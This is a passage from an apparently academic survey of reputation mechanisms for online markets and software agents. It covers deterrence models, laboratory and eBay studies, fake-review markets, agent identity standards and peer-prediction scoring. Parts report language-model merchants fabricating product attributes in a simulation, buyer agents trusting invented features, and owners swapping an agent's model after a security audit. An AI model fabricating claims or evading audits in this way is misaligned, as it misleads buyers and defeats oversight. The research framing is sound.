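A record can also become so good that it no longer deters its owner from cheating. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player that deals with a succession of short-lived ones. In the example market, buyers think the seller may be either honest by nature, always doing the work properly, or an ordinary seller that follows its own interest. Earlier work had shown that a sufficiently patient ordinary seller can earn nearly as much as if it could bind itself to honesty. Cripps and colleagues showed that this advantage does not last if buyers observe the seller's conduct only through noisy signals.

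Once buyers are nearly convinced that a seller is honest, they attribute a bad report to bad luck and barely change their opinion, so an occasional skimped job costs the seller almost nothing. But many such jobs lead to slightly more bad reports than an honest seller would get, and in the long run buyers almost surely learn what kind of seller it is. Under perfect monitoring, where buyers see everything the seller does, a reputation can be permanent because a single cheat reveals that the seller is dishonest.

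Honest trade can continue after buyers learn that a seller is self-interested. Under an arrangement like Dellarocas's, each bad report penalizes the seller, so buyers need not believe in its good nature. The loss in earnings can be modest. In a worked example by Cripps and colleagues, a long-lived player earns 1 per round without trust and nearly 2 at first with a reputation. If signals are right nine times in ten, their formula gives it at most 1.875 per round once its partners know its type. Their theorem also describes only what happens eventually, not how soon. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), the same three economists study the case where opinions of a player are not public, which is closer to personalized scores.

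A score computed as a simple average has the same weakness in a cruder form. A seller with 400 good reports and no bad ones needs more than 200 bad reports in a row to fall below the two-thirds threshold. Even if every skimped job drew a bad report, the seller could skimp 200 times and gain 1,000 before buyers stopped hiring it. If buyers looked only at its last 30 reports, the eleventh bad one would put it below the threshold. Ten skimped jobs would still go unpunished, which is too many to deter cheating, so the penalty has to start with the first or second bad report.

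Cripps and colleagues concluded that a lasting reputation needs a source of new uncertainty about the player, such as a chance that its character changes over time. Software agents may provide this uncertainty, because an owner can replace the program behind a seller overnight and keep the name. A buyer therefore has good reason to give last month's reports more weight than last year's.

### Strangers, feedback and lasting partners

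In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested how 144 Penn State University students respond to such incentives. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer could spend 35 cents on an item worth 50 cents to them. Shipping the item cost the seller 20 cents and left both with 50. If the seller kept the money without shipping, the seller ended with 70 and the buyer with nothing. Cheating therefore gained the seller 20 cents, a third more than the honest profit of 15, much like the 5 against 4 in the example market. Participants switched between the two roles and knew when the experiment would end.

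Participants played in one of three markets. In the strangers market, they never met the same person twice in the same role and saw no history. In the feedback market, pairs rotated in the same way, but buyers saw the seller's complete shipping record, which the computer recorded accurately. In the partners market, the same pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds.

| Market | Share of chances on which buyers bought | Share when the seller had no record |
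|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | 83% | 93% |

The feedback market completed 2.8 times as many of the possible trades as the strangers market, and the partners market completed 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. Standard game theory predicts no gap between the feedback and partners markets, because buyers in both had equally good information about the seller. Bolton and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a buyer that tries a seller with no record produces information that mostly helps other buyers. In the feedback market, such purchases returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying. Buyers who had lost money to one seller also trusted others less. When the seller had shipped its last order, about 67% of buyers made a purchase if their own last purchase had gone well, compared with 58% if it had not.

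The deterrence condition helps to explain the difference in honesty. In the feedback market, a seller received an order 65% of the time if it had shipped its last one and 33% of the time if it had not. Each chance to sell with a bad last entry therefore cost it about 5 cents, and it needed three chances on average to get an order and repair the entry. It lost about 15 cents in total, less than the 20 it gained by not shipping. Among partners, the rates were about 97% and 36%, and the loss was about 26 cents. This rough calculation leaves out buyers' reaction to older failures, which Bolton and colleagues also detected, so the true loss in the feedback market was probably somewhat larger.

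The approaching end of the game did not hurt trade in the feedback and partner markets until the last two rounds, when trade collapsed. Some sellers were honest without any incentive, since strangers shipped 36% of the orders they received.

Designers of software agents should treat these results with some care. A program that computes its best move has no honesty of its own unless its owner builds it in, so it could behave worse than the students near the end. On the other hand, a software buyer need not blame one seller for another's cheating, and it can refuse a seller with a bad last entry every time instead of two thirds of the time. The problem of who will try a newcomer would remain, because it comes from the payoffs.

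### What an established name earned on eBay

In the laboratory, prices were fixed and records were guaranteed to be true. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a test in a working market. One co-author, an eBay dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000, prepared 198 matched pairs of lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his own name and the other to one of seven new identities. Of the lots listed under his own name, 63% sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new identities. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established seller, though the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to about 17%.

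The premium may not come entirely from the public score. Bidders who had already left feedback for the dealer accounted for 24% of the bidder-and-lot combinations under his own name and 11% under the new names, so some may have relied on their own experience of him. Resnick and colleagues also gave three of the new sellers one or two negative ratings and found no measurable effect on sales, though the test had only 35 pairs. Their main conjecture is that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing, which barely changed, and never opened the detailed record. Software buyers could read the whole record with almost no effort, so the lack of reaction to negative ratings probably reflects human habits and page design more than how agents would behave.

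Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found in *Market Transparency* that more accurate reports on eBay improved outcomes mainly because sellers cheated less, not because bad sellers left.

Resnick and colleagues could not say whether the premium was large enough to deter cheating, because they had no measure of what a cheat would gain. In the example market, an 8.1% premium on a price of 10 would be 0.81 per job, and at *d* = 0.9 the premiums on all future jobs would be worth about 7.3. If a seller with a ruined name can return at no cost as a newcomer, it loses only those premiums. Buyers would then have to catch about 69% of skimped jobs to deter cheating, roughly five times the share that permanent exclusion requires.

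## Fixing identities and admitting newcomers

A bad record hurts a seller only while it has to keep using the same name. Suppose sellers in the example market can register a new name for free, and buyers treat a seller with no record as well as one with a good record. A seller that skimps and gets a bad report can return the next day under another name at no loss, which researchers call whitewashing. It can skimp on every job and expect to earn 90 over its ten jobs at *d* = 0.9, while an honest seller earns 40.

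Buyers who notice sellers returning under new names will start to distrust every new name, including those of honest newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes two cases from a 1998 newspaper report. An online support group banished a woman who had told it invented stories of illness and abuse, and she then told more stories in other groups. After a girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies, members started checking that everyone really was such a parent, and their suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

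### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation can survive when players can change their names freely. In their model, players in a large population are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. Each round, a fixed share of players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but can't tell a player that has taken a new name from a newcomer.

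When names are permanent, full cooperation is stable if everyone defects for one round against any player that cheated in the previous round. A player that can change its name at will can cheat and escape this punishment. Ending all cooperation after a single defection would still deter cheating, but one defection caused by a mistyped key would set off a general breakdown, as in Kandori's contagion.

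A convention that newcomers pay dues does work. The newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a player stays ten rounds on average, like the seller in the example, and the established player has to defect in about 58% of these meetings. The population then gets about 95% of the value of full cooperation. If players stay only five rounds on average, it gets 89%, because newcomers make up more of the population.

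Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. A player that defects gains 1 at once and can return as a newcomer, so established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to outweigh that gain. Each defection lowers the players' combined payoff, so the best convention creates this gap with as few defections as possible. Defections by established players against newcomers do this most efficiently, because each one both lowers the newcomer's payoff and raises the established player's.

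In a large population, somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round. A rule that penalized newcomers only after a round with cheating might seem fairer, but it would still penalize them nearly always, and one player's decision to cheat would hardly change that.

The result assumes accurate public records, which few markets have. But a market with prices can lose less value than the game does. A defection destroys value, while a low price for a newcomer's work only moves money from seller to buyer, and an honest job still creates a value of 9.

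### What a new name has to cost

Let a fresh identity cost F, whether in fees or in lost early business. A seller that skimps has a 0.9 probability of still being in business for the next job, and buyers detect skimping half the time, so its expected loss is 0.45 × F. To deter skimping, this loss must be at least the 5 that the seller gains by skimping, so F must be at least 11.1, nearly the profit from three honest jobs. Honest newcomers also pay this 11.1, which reduces their expected lifetime profit from 40 to 28.9. If buyers caught 90% of skimped jobs, an F of 6.2 would be enough.

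Deterring sellers that expect less business takes a larger F, because they are less likely to be around to pay it. At *d* = 0.75, the required F is 13.3. With a flat fee of 14 in this market, sellers that expect at least 3.5 jobs would gain by entering and working honestly, while those that expect fewer would stay away, including the ones that planned to skimp. The fee would also keep out sellers that are honest by nature but only want to do one or two jobs.

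That result depends on every seller having the same costs and valuing money equally. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee would have to be about 111 to keep a wealthy player honest, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 during its whole stay, so the fee would exclude the poor. Agent markets may be at least as unequal, since a student's agent could compete with one run by a multinational.

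The timing of the payment also matters. Suppose newcomers do their first three jobs at cost, for 6 instead of 10. They give up about 10.8 in profit, which is nearly enough. But a newcomer that skimps on its first job still gains 5, and if buyers find out, it only has to start the three jobs again, which costs it about 1.5 on average, so it will skimp immediately. A fee avoids this because the seller pays before it can cheat.

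Small first jobs avoid it by reducing the gain from skimping, which is only 0.5 on a job one-tenth the normal size. Four turns of such work cost the newcomer about 12.4 in forgone profit, which deters skimping both during those turns and afterwards. But each small job creates only 0.9 of value instead of 9. Friedman and Resnick ranked slow starts below dues paid to established players for a similar reason.

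### Five ways to make a name last

The table compares the main options in the example market, with half of all skimped jobs coming to light.

| Method | What a fresh start costs a cheat | Cost to openness | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | 11.1 | Shuts out poor owners and short stays | Low, unless the payment reveals the payer |
| Deposit | 10 | Ties up money and needs a trusted judge | The judge sees disputed work |
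| Small first jobs | Four turns at a tenth of normal size | Newcomers start slowly | None |
| One identity per person | All future trade in that market, worth 36 | Shuts out anyone the issuer cannot verify | The issuer learns who takes part |
| Certificate for a domain or organisation | The price of another domain or company | Favours owners that already have one | Publicly links the agent to its owner |

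A deposit can be smaller than a fee because a seller who skimps loses it at once. An honest seller gets it back on leaving and gives up only the use of the money in the meantime. But deposits require an authority to decide who skimped, and Friedman and Resnick preferred fees for that reason. They also considered sharing the fees among participants, but worried that people would then stay on just to collect their share. Software agents would make this worse, since keeping an idle one registered costs its owner almost nothing.

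Issuing each person a single identity makes the penalty much larger, because a seller with a ruined name cannot come back at all. It need not end anonymity. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that failures of accountability usually come from disposable identities and not from anonymity itself, and propose in-person events, "pseudonym parties", at which each real person gets one virtual persona. Friedman and Resnick describe a cryptographic method, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper:

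1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real signature.
2. The issuer checks that this person has never applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter.
3. The applicant opens the envelope and uses the signed letter as proof that the pseudonym is their only one.

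The issuer knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym each person has. It could still guess by matching the latest applicant to the next new pseudonym to appear, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. A cheat could also borrow another person's identity to apply again.

The scheme can be voluntary. Buyers can distrust any seller that has not committed to a single identity, which gives honest sellers a reason to commit. But the designer has to decide how large a market one identity should cover. If it covers all online auctions, a cheat's bad record follows it to all of them, but a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name.

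### Giving newcomers a first job

A software buyer that always picks the seller with the best record will send every order to established sellers. Newcomers never get to build a record, and the established sellers face less and less competition. Bolton and colleagues also found that an individual buyer has little to gain from trying a newcomer.

If newcomers do their first job free and half of them are honest, that job is worth 7.5 to the buyer on average, against a gain of 5 from an established seller. The buyer does better with newcomers as long as more than a third of them are honest. The newcomer earns 10 less than on an ordinary job, so an entry fee of 1.1 would bring its total dues to the required 11.1. Most of the dues then go to the buyer that takes the risk. A dishonest seller could place the free order itself under a second name and pay the dues to itself, so the defences against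 false identities have to prevent this.

Another option is for the party without a record to go first. Friedman and Resnick report this custom among people trading cards for the game *Magic* online, where the newcomer sends a card first. In the example market, an established buyer could pay a newcomer on delivery. Refusing to pay would still gain the buyer 10, but if half of such refusals were discovered and sellers then shunned the buyer, it would lose an average of 22.5 in future trade.

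Paying on delivery protects the buyer, but it does not discourage whitewashing. A cheat that returns under a new name earns the normal 4 per job until buyers trust it enough to pay in advance, and then it can skimp again. The market still needs a fee or deposit to make the old name worth keeping.

### When the program or owner behind a name changes

An agent's owner can change its model, instructions or tools while keeping its name and record. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier whose agent passes a security audit and then quietly gets a new model. The agent's certificate is still valid, though nobody has audited the program now running.

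One proposed standard ties each agent to a domain name. A registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain, issues a new certificate for each version of the agent, and records it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The domain stays the same across versions, so a scoring service can collect reports under it and still see which version was registered at the time of each job.

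This would let buyers judge honesty and skill separately, following Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between a seller that chooses to skimp and one that lacks ability. Deliberate skimping is mostly the owner's doing, so reports of it should still count after an update. Reports about quality describe a particular version, so they should count for less. Resetting the whole record would penalise an owner for fixing a bug, while ignoring the update would let an owner build a good reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

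The system depends on owners declaring their updates. Monitors compare an agent's public address records and published description with the log, but they do not inspect the running program. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is running to future work.

In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to let an agent prove cryptographically, after the fact, that an output came from its registered configuration. The agent's identity combines a commitment to its code, a digest of its configuration, which may cover the model's weights, instructions and tool permissions, and the verified identity of the responsible user. Each update adds a signed link to a chain. In their prototype, generating a proof took about 39 to 48 seconds in one test and over three minutes when the data grew to 16 kilobytes, while checking one took under a tenth of a second.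 Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve the strongest proofs for disputes. An owner that rents its model from another company may be unable to commit to the weights, since it never sees them.

A name can also pass to a new owner. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, represents each agent as a token that its owner can sell. Feedback attaches to the token's number, so the buyer gets the agent's record too. The owner can edit the file that describes the agent and gives its address, and the feedback stays the same.

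One advantage of letting sellers sell their names is that it can keep them honest on their last job. If a new name costs 11.1, an entrant will pay up to that much for a clean old one. A seller who skimped on its last job would gain 5 but have an even chance of ruining a name worth 11.1, so it would work honestly as long as reports arrive before the sale. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which selling a name on leaving has this effect.

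The highest bidder for a good record may be a cheat. A record that wins a single prepaid order for 100 is worth 90 to a seller that intends to skimp on it. The blockchain records each sale of a token, so buyers can discount any feedback from before the latest one. Courtney and colleagues go further and require the registration authority to revoke the old registration when control of a domain changes. The authority detects such changes by rechecking control at each renewal and new version, watching the registrar's ownership records, and looking for a different operator registering the same domain. These checks might miss the sale of the company that owns the domain, or an owner who privately hands over the keys to a token.

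An owner could also pay 11.1 for one name, accept a thousand prepaid orders under it and skimp on all of them, gaining 5,000 more than by honest work before the first report arrived. To prevent this, the system has to require a deposit for each open order, so that the cost of a name grows with the business done under it, or cap the number of prepaid orders a new name may accept.

### Tying an agent to someone who answers for it

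Some agents exist for a single job and have no future trade to lose, so the record has to belong to something that lasts longer. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of this problem at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Existing identifiers often don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it, and an agent may also create subagents for part of its work. If each copy has its own record, an owner can escape a bad one by starting another copy. If all copies share the owner's record, one faulty agent can damage the rest, as in Hales's groups.

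Reports of dishonesty are usually better attached to the principal than to the individual agent, because the principal decides how its agents behave and collects the profit. An Agent Name Service registration can include a legal entity identifier, a standard code for an organisation, which lets a scoring service combine the records of all agents that share it. The code is optional, so a principal can leave it out after a scandal, but buyers can treat agents without one as newcomers and require the usual dues.

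The minimum registration requires control of a domain but no proof of who owns it. An impostor can register a domain that resembles a supplier's and pass the check, so the buyer must already know the right domain or ask for proof of the organisation behind it. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch the service as an open standard. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the published specifications are still drafts.

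x401 starts from the person instead of the domain. It is a draft protocol that lets a website demand credentials before it grants access, for example proof of residence or of a professional qualification. Buchner (2026), in *Introducing x401*, argues that agents should have no identity of their own and should inherit that of the person who authorised them, within a signed mandate that limits what they may do and spend. The specification requires less than this. Buchner and Agarwal, in *x401*, make it optional to link the credentials to a particular agent or to include evidence of delegation. A basic exchange shows that someone with the right credentials approved a response to that website's request, but does not show which agent is making the call.

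Governments have asked for even less. Courtney and colleagues see regulators moving towards mandatory agent identity, and cite the European Union's AI Act and a request for comments on agent security from a United States standards body. The article they cite from the Act mainly requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, not who is responsible for it. The request for comments does not yet establish an identity scheme.

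Linking agents to people threatens privacy more as more services share the link. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The service selling the ticket needs to know that the agent may buy it, but not these private details. If several services can match the agent's identifier, they could combine their records and work them out. Buchner and Agarwal warn of the same risk when a person uses one credential repeatedly. Reputation needs some linking, because reports have to accumulate under an identifier, but Friedman and Resnick's single pseudonym for each market would confine the linking to that market.

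A seller that takes 10 and skimps can pass all of these checks. Ethereum's proposal states that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. Courtney and colleagues limit their protocol to identity and leave security audits and records of behaviour to other providers. Even a perfect proof that the registered program did a job would not show that it did the job well. Only the buyer or someone who inspects the work can report on the quality.

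## Collecting truthful reports

The five-turn suspension in the example market is based on skimped work getting a bad report 60% of the time and honest work 10% of the time. Both rates depend on what buyers choose to report. If half of the buyers who would have complained stayed silent, the rates would fall to 30% and 5%, and buyers would have to refuse a seller for thirteen turns after each bad report, instead of five, to deter skimping. Reports are also inaccurate when buyers soften them out of kindness or fear of revenge, when sellers buy praise, and when competitors lie.

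### Silence

Filing a report takes effort and mainly helps other buyers. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis's 2015 study of eBay for the finding that buyers are also less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. The median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, so ratings gave buyers little help in choosing between sellers. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all its sales, including unrated ones, so that a missing rating lowered the seller's score. The median fell to about two thirds. They then ran an experiment in which eBay's search results favoured sellers who scored high on this measure, and buyers who saw those results were more likely to return to eBay.

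The same correction matters in the example market. Suppose 70% of buyers who receive honest work report it, and 20% of those who receive skimped work do. A seller that skimps on half its jobs collects 35 good reports and 10 bad ones per hundred jobs. Its score is 78%, well above the two-thirds threshold, yet buyers who hire it lose 2.5 per job on average. Dividing good reports by all jobs gives this seller 35% and a seller that never skimps 70%, and the hiring threshold becomes 47%. However, this measure makes a seller look worse than it is if its customers rarely rate anyone.

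An owner can program its buyer agent to report every job, so effort need not be an obstacle. But some owners will turn reporting off, because a report reveals what the owner buys and from whom, and it helps the owner's competitors find good sellers.

### Retaliation and kindness

Until 2008, eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate if it was negative. eBay then stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. Klein and colleagues studied this change and found that more accurate reports made sellers cheat less.

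One-sided rating does not suit a market where the same agents buy and sell. The alternative is to hide both ratings until both sides have filed or a deadline has passed. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues tested this in a large experiment on Airbnb, a site for renting homes. Users wrote more reviews, retaliated less and gave lower ratings, although the change did not reduce the business that went to bad hosts and guests. Agents without a trusted site to hold the ratings can use cryptography:

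1. Each side publishes a fingerprint of its rating combined with a random number. The fingerprint fixes the rating without revealing it.
2. Once both fingerprints are public, each side publishes the rating and the number, and anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

A side that dislikes the other's rating can still refuse to reveal its own, but can't change it. Neither method stops a seller from turning away buyers with a history of harsh ratings.

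Lenient ratings given out of kindness are harder to prevent by design. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied a large online labour market where employers and workers rate each other and where scores had risen sharply. The data covered more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years, according to their slides on *Reputation Inflation*. Part of the rise came from more satisfied raters, but Filippas et al. attribute at least 35–45% of it to lower standards. When the market later introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while the feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public.

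*Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes the rise in ratings to raters' wish not to harm the person they rate. What counts as a harmful rating depends on the average. If most workers have 4.8 stars out of 5, a four-star rating will lose a worker jobs, so an employer who was fairly satisfied gives five. That raises the average, and soon 4.8 looks poor too. This potential for harm also makes ratings effective, so a designer cannot simply remove it.

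A software agent doesn't feel embarrassed about giving a bad rating, but it may still inflate its ratings if its owner wants good terms from the seller next time. Asking for facts instead of stars leaves less room for this. For example, a buyer can report that the file arrived on Tuesday and failed two of nine tests, and that report will mean the same thing even if average ratings rise.

### Bought praise

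He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed this trade directly by sending research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified about 1,500 products with sellers recruiting there. In a later count they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. A recruit searched for the product by keyword, bought it, waited about ten days, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. Sellers of about 15% of the products added a commission, averaging $6.24.

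Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a verified purchase. The label was little help in telling true reviews from false ones. Among the products He and colleagues tracked, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted had the label, compared with 96% of those it kept.

The number of reviews per week roughly doubled once recruiting began, and the average rating rose by about a tenth of a star for two weeks. To isolate the effect on sales, He and colleagues compared 74 products whose sellers happened to begin recruiting around mid-March 2020 with the other recruiting products. Amazon deleted reviews on a large scale at that time, so the 74 products got almost no extra reviews. Their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while that of the others improved by about 16%.

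After recruiting stopped, ratings fell below their earlier level and the share of one-star reviews rose. For products less than 60 days old when recruiting began, that share passed 20% two months after recruiting ended. These products seem mostly to have been poor, although economists had suggested that good new products might use bought reviews to get started, much as they use advertising. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews, with a median delay of 53 days. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers had their extra sales before the deletions.

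He and colleagues calculated how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one false review. Counting Amazon's 8% commission, PayPal's fee and sales tax, the number is (1.175 − *m*) ÷ (*m* − 0.08), where *m* is the profit margin before fees as a share of the price. In the example market, honest work costs the seller 6 on a price of 10, so *m* is 0.4 and the seller needs 2.4 extra orders. A seller that skimps has a margin of 0.9 and needs only about one extra order for every three false reviews, so dishonest sellers recover the cost of false reviews more easily.

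Colluding is even easier for a software seller, because it does not have to do any work for its accomplice. It pays only the fees and tax, which come to about 1.75 on a price of 10 at the same rates, and almost nothing if the two deal directly.

### Slander

He and colleagues expected fake negative reviews to be rare on Amazon. An attacker has to pay its competitor full price with no refund, and the sales the competitor loses are spread over many other products.

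In the example market, a rival would pay 10 for a job to file a false complaint. A five-turn suspension costs the victim about 11 in lost trade, so a single rival that captured all of it would barely recover its money, and a rival that shared it with others would lose money. Permanent exclusion would cost the victim about 19, so harsher punishment makes slander more attractive. If anyone can complain without having bought anything, slander is free under either rule.

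### Reports after generated text became cheap

Sellers in the Facebook groups wanted reviews that looked real, so they recruited Americans with a history of reviewing and encouraged them to write at length and add photos. Amazon's filters were more likely to catch bots and low-paid foreign workers with limited English. Language models have since made fluent, specific and varied reviews almost free to produce.

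AI-generated text matters most on sites that accept reviews from anyone, where writing used to take most of the effort and both praise and slander now take almost none. It matters much less where a reviewer must have bought the product, because the product was already the main expense and most recruits wrote for no extra pay. Filters can no longer learn much from a review's prose, which was already a poor guide in 2020. The reviews Amazon deleted were longer than those it kept, averaging 237 characters against 199, and had nearly twice as many photos. Reviewers' behaviour was more useful to Amazon, and its deletions in March 2020 fell heavily on particular reviewers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake reviews, in force since October 2024, covers reviews generated by AI, though enforcement requires a company to pursue.

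Language-model buyers do not seem to be safer from invented text. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four models pairs of listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with made-up features. When the padded listing had only one invented feature, the most sceptical model chose it 80% of the time. The other three chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time, however many features were added. The study tested sellers' claims, not reviews, but a buyer agent that trusts detailed claims in a listing will probably trust them in a review.

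### Receipts and repeat orders

If reports take little effort to write, a market can require evidence that a deal took place. The buyer and seller both sign a record of the order, the payment goes through a channel that others can check, and the scoring service ignores any report without this evidence. Ethereum's proposal for agents lets feedback include proof of payment but does not require it.

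Requiring a receipt with each report stops outsiders from slandering a seller and forces a competitor to buy something at full price before filing a false report. It does less to prevent bought praise, because the seller can return an accomplice's payment, so the two lose only the fees that third parties keep. A scoring service could therefore weight each report by the fee paid on the deal instead of by its price. Otherwise, two accomplices could pass the same 1,000 back and forth and build an impressive record for only the cost of the transfers.

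Buyers' later behaviour also provides evidence, without anyone having to file a report. Suppose 60% of buyers who got honest work order from the same seller again, but only 10% of those who got skimped work do. A repeat order then multiplies the odds that the first job was honest by six. Buyers are also unlikely to reorder just to be kind, since they would risk another 10. But a repeat order may only show that the seller is cheap or that switching is awkward, and many buyers need a job done only once. Accomplices can place repeat orders as easily as first ones, and anyone who collects order histories learns a lot about the buyers.

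### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A market usually cannot check whether a buyer's report is accurate, since only the buyer saw the work, so it cannot pay directly for accuracy. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed checking each report against another buyer's report on the same seller, a method known as peer prediction.

Suppose half the sellers are good and do a satisfactory job 80% of the time, while the other half are bad and do so 30% of the time. If a buyer with no other information gets a satisfactory job, the probability that its seller is good rises from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or 0.727. The buyer should expect another customer of that seller to get a satisfactory job with probability 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. After an unsatisfactory job, the same calculation gives 0.411.

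The buyer only has to report "good" or "bad". The system converts "good" into a forecast of 0.664 and "bad" into a forecast of 0.411, and compares the forecast with what another buyer reports, counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0. The penalty is the square of the difference. If the other buyer tells the truth, the expected penalties are:

| Job received | Penalty for reporting "good" | Penalty for reporting "bad" |
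|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Bad | 0.306 | 0.242 |

Telling the truth carries the lower expected penalty in both rows. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since no buyer gains by lying while the others are truthful.

The system can add a fixed payment so that buyers do not lose by taking part. In an earlier version of their paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) explain how to balance the budget. If the system scores buyer A's report against buyer B's, it charges A's payment to a third buyer, C. B then has no stake in A's payment, and C cannot change what it owes by changing its own report.

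In this example, an honest report earns on average only 0.064 more than a lie, so the designer has to scale up the payments to outweigh any other motive. If a seller offers 1 for a false "good", the payments must be multiplied by about 16. If the seller refunds the whole price of 10, they must be multiplied by about 157, and one unlucky honest report could then cost the buyer 69, nearly seven times the price of the job. Peer prediction can overcome mild kindness or laziness, but using it to counter bribery is expensive.

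The method also depends on buyers holding the beliefs that the system assigns to them. A buyer tells the truth about a bad job only if it expects another buyer to report "good" with a probability below 0.537, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Suppose a buyer has hired a seller many times, is sure that the seller is good, and then gets its first bad job. It still expects others to report "good" 80% of the time, so it would lose 0.311 by telling the truth and only 0.179 by lying. The method thus discourages experienced buyers from warning that something has changed, which is the report other buyers most need.

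The incentive also shrinks as a seller's reputation becomes established. Miller and colleagues extended the method to buyers who arrive one after another, adjusting the forecasts to reflect earlier reports. Once earlier reports make a seller 95% likely to be good, the forecast is 0.790 after a good job and 0.722 after a bad one. A truthful report then earns only 0.005 more on average than a lie, about a fourteenth of the original margin.

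### When everyone agrees to praise

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but not the only one. If all buyers always report "good", each forecasts another "good" with probability 0.664, and the penalty is 0.336 squared, or 0.113. The average penalty for truthful reporting is higher, at 0.232. If all buyers always report "bad", the penalty is 0.169, which is also lower than for truthful reporting. Buyers therefore have a reason to always report "good", and sellers would gladly encourage it.

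*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted, rather than rewarding agreement itself. Each buyer reports on its job and forecasts what share of the seller's other customers will report "good". The answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of the forecasts, and the buyer also earns a smaller score for an accurate forecast. If everyone reports "good" and everyone forecasts this, the ratio is 1 and the answer earns nothing. With many truthful buyers in the example market, answers earn about 0.10 on average. A buyer that got a good job expects 0.08 for reporting truthfully and −0.37 for lying. However, the method needs a large group of buyers for each seller, which a new seller does not have.

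In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a method that pays buyers 1 when two of them agree about the same seller and subtracts 1 when their reports on two different sellers agree. It needs neither forecasts nor known probabilities. Truthful buyers agree 63% of the time about the same seller and 50.5% of the time about different sellers, so they earn 0.125 per comparison on average. If everybody always reports "good", both rates are 100% and they earn nothing.

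Buyers can still earn more than they would by reporting truthfully if they coordinate on an easily observed feature that varies between sellers. Suppose they all report "good" for sellers whose names begin with A to M and "bad" for the rest, with half the sellers in each group. Their reports always match when they rate the same seller and match half the time when they rate different sellers, so they earn 0.5, four times what truthful reports earn. People might find this hard to arrange, but programs would not. The most likely rule is to copy the published score, reporting "good" for sellers that already have a high one. The reports would then reinforce existing reputations without any buyer examining the work.

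Occasional inspection can prevent this. A lone buyer that told the truth while the rest followed the alphabet would lose 0.5 per report, and following the alphabet produces a false report on half of all jobs. If an inspector checks one job in twenty, a fine of 20 for each false report makes telling the truth at least as good for the buyer as following the alphabet. This again requires a trusted judge, but the judge checks 5% of jobs instead of every dispute.

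### Penalising sellers when the truth stays hidden

Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty to account for errors in the reports instead of changing the reports themselves. In their simulated marketplace, 30 merchants run by language models compete over several rounds with products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. Any listed attribute that the catalogue does not support counts as fabrication. The platform never observes whether a listing is true, only a complaint rate that combines complaints from misled buyers with mistaken complaints from satisfied ones.

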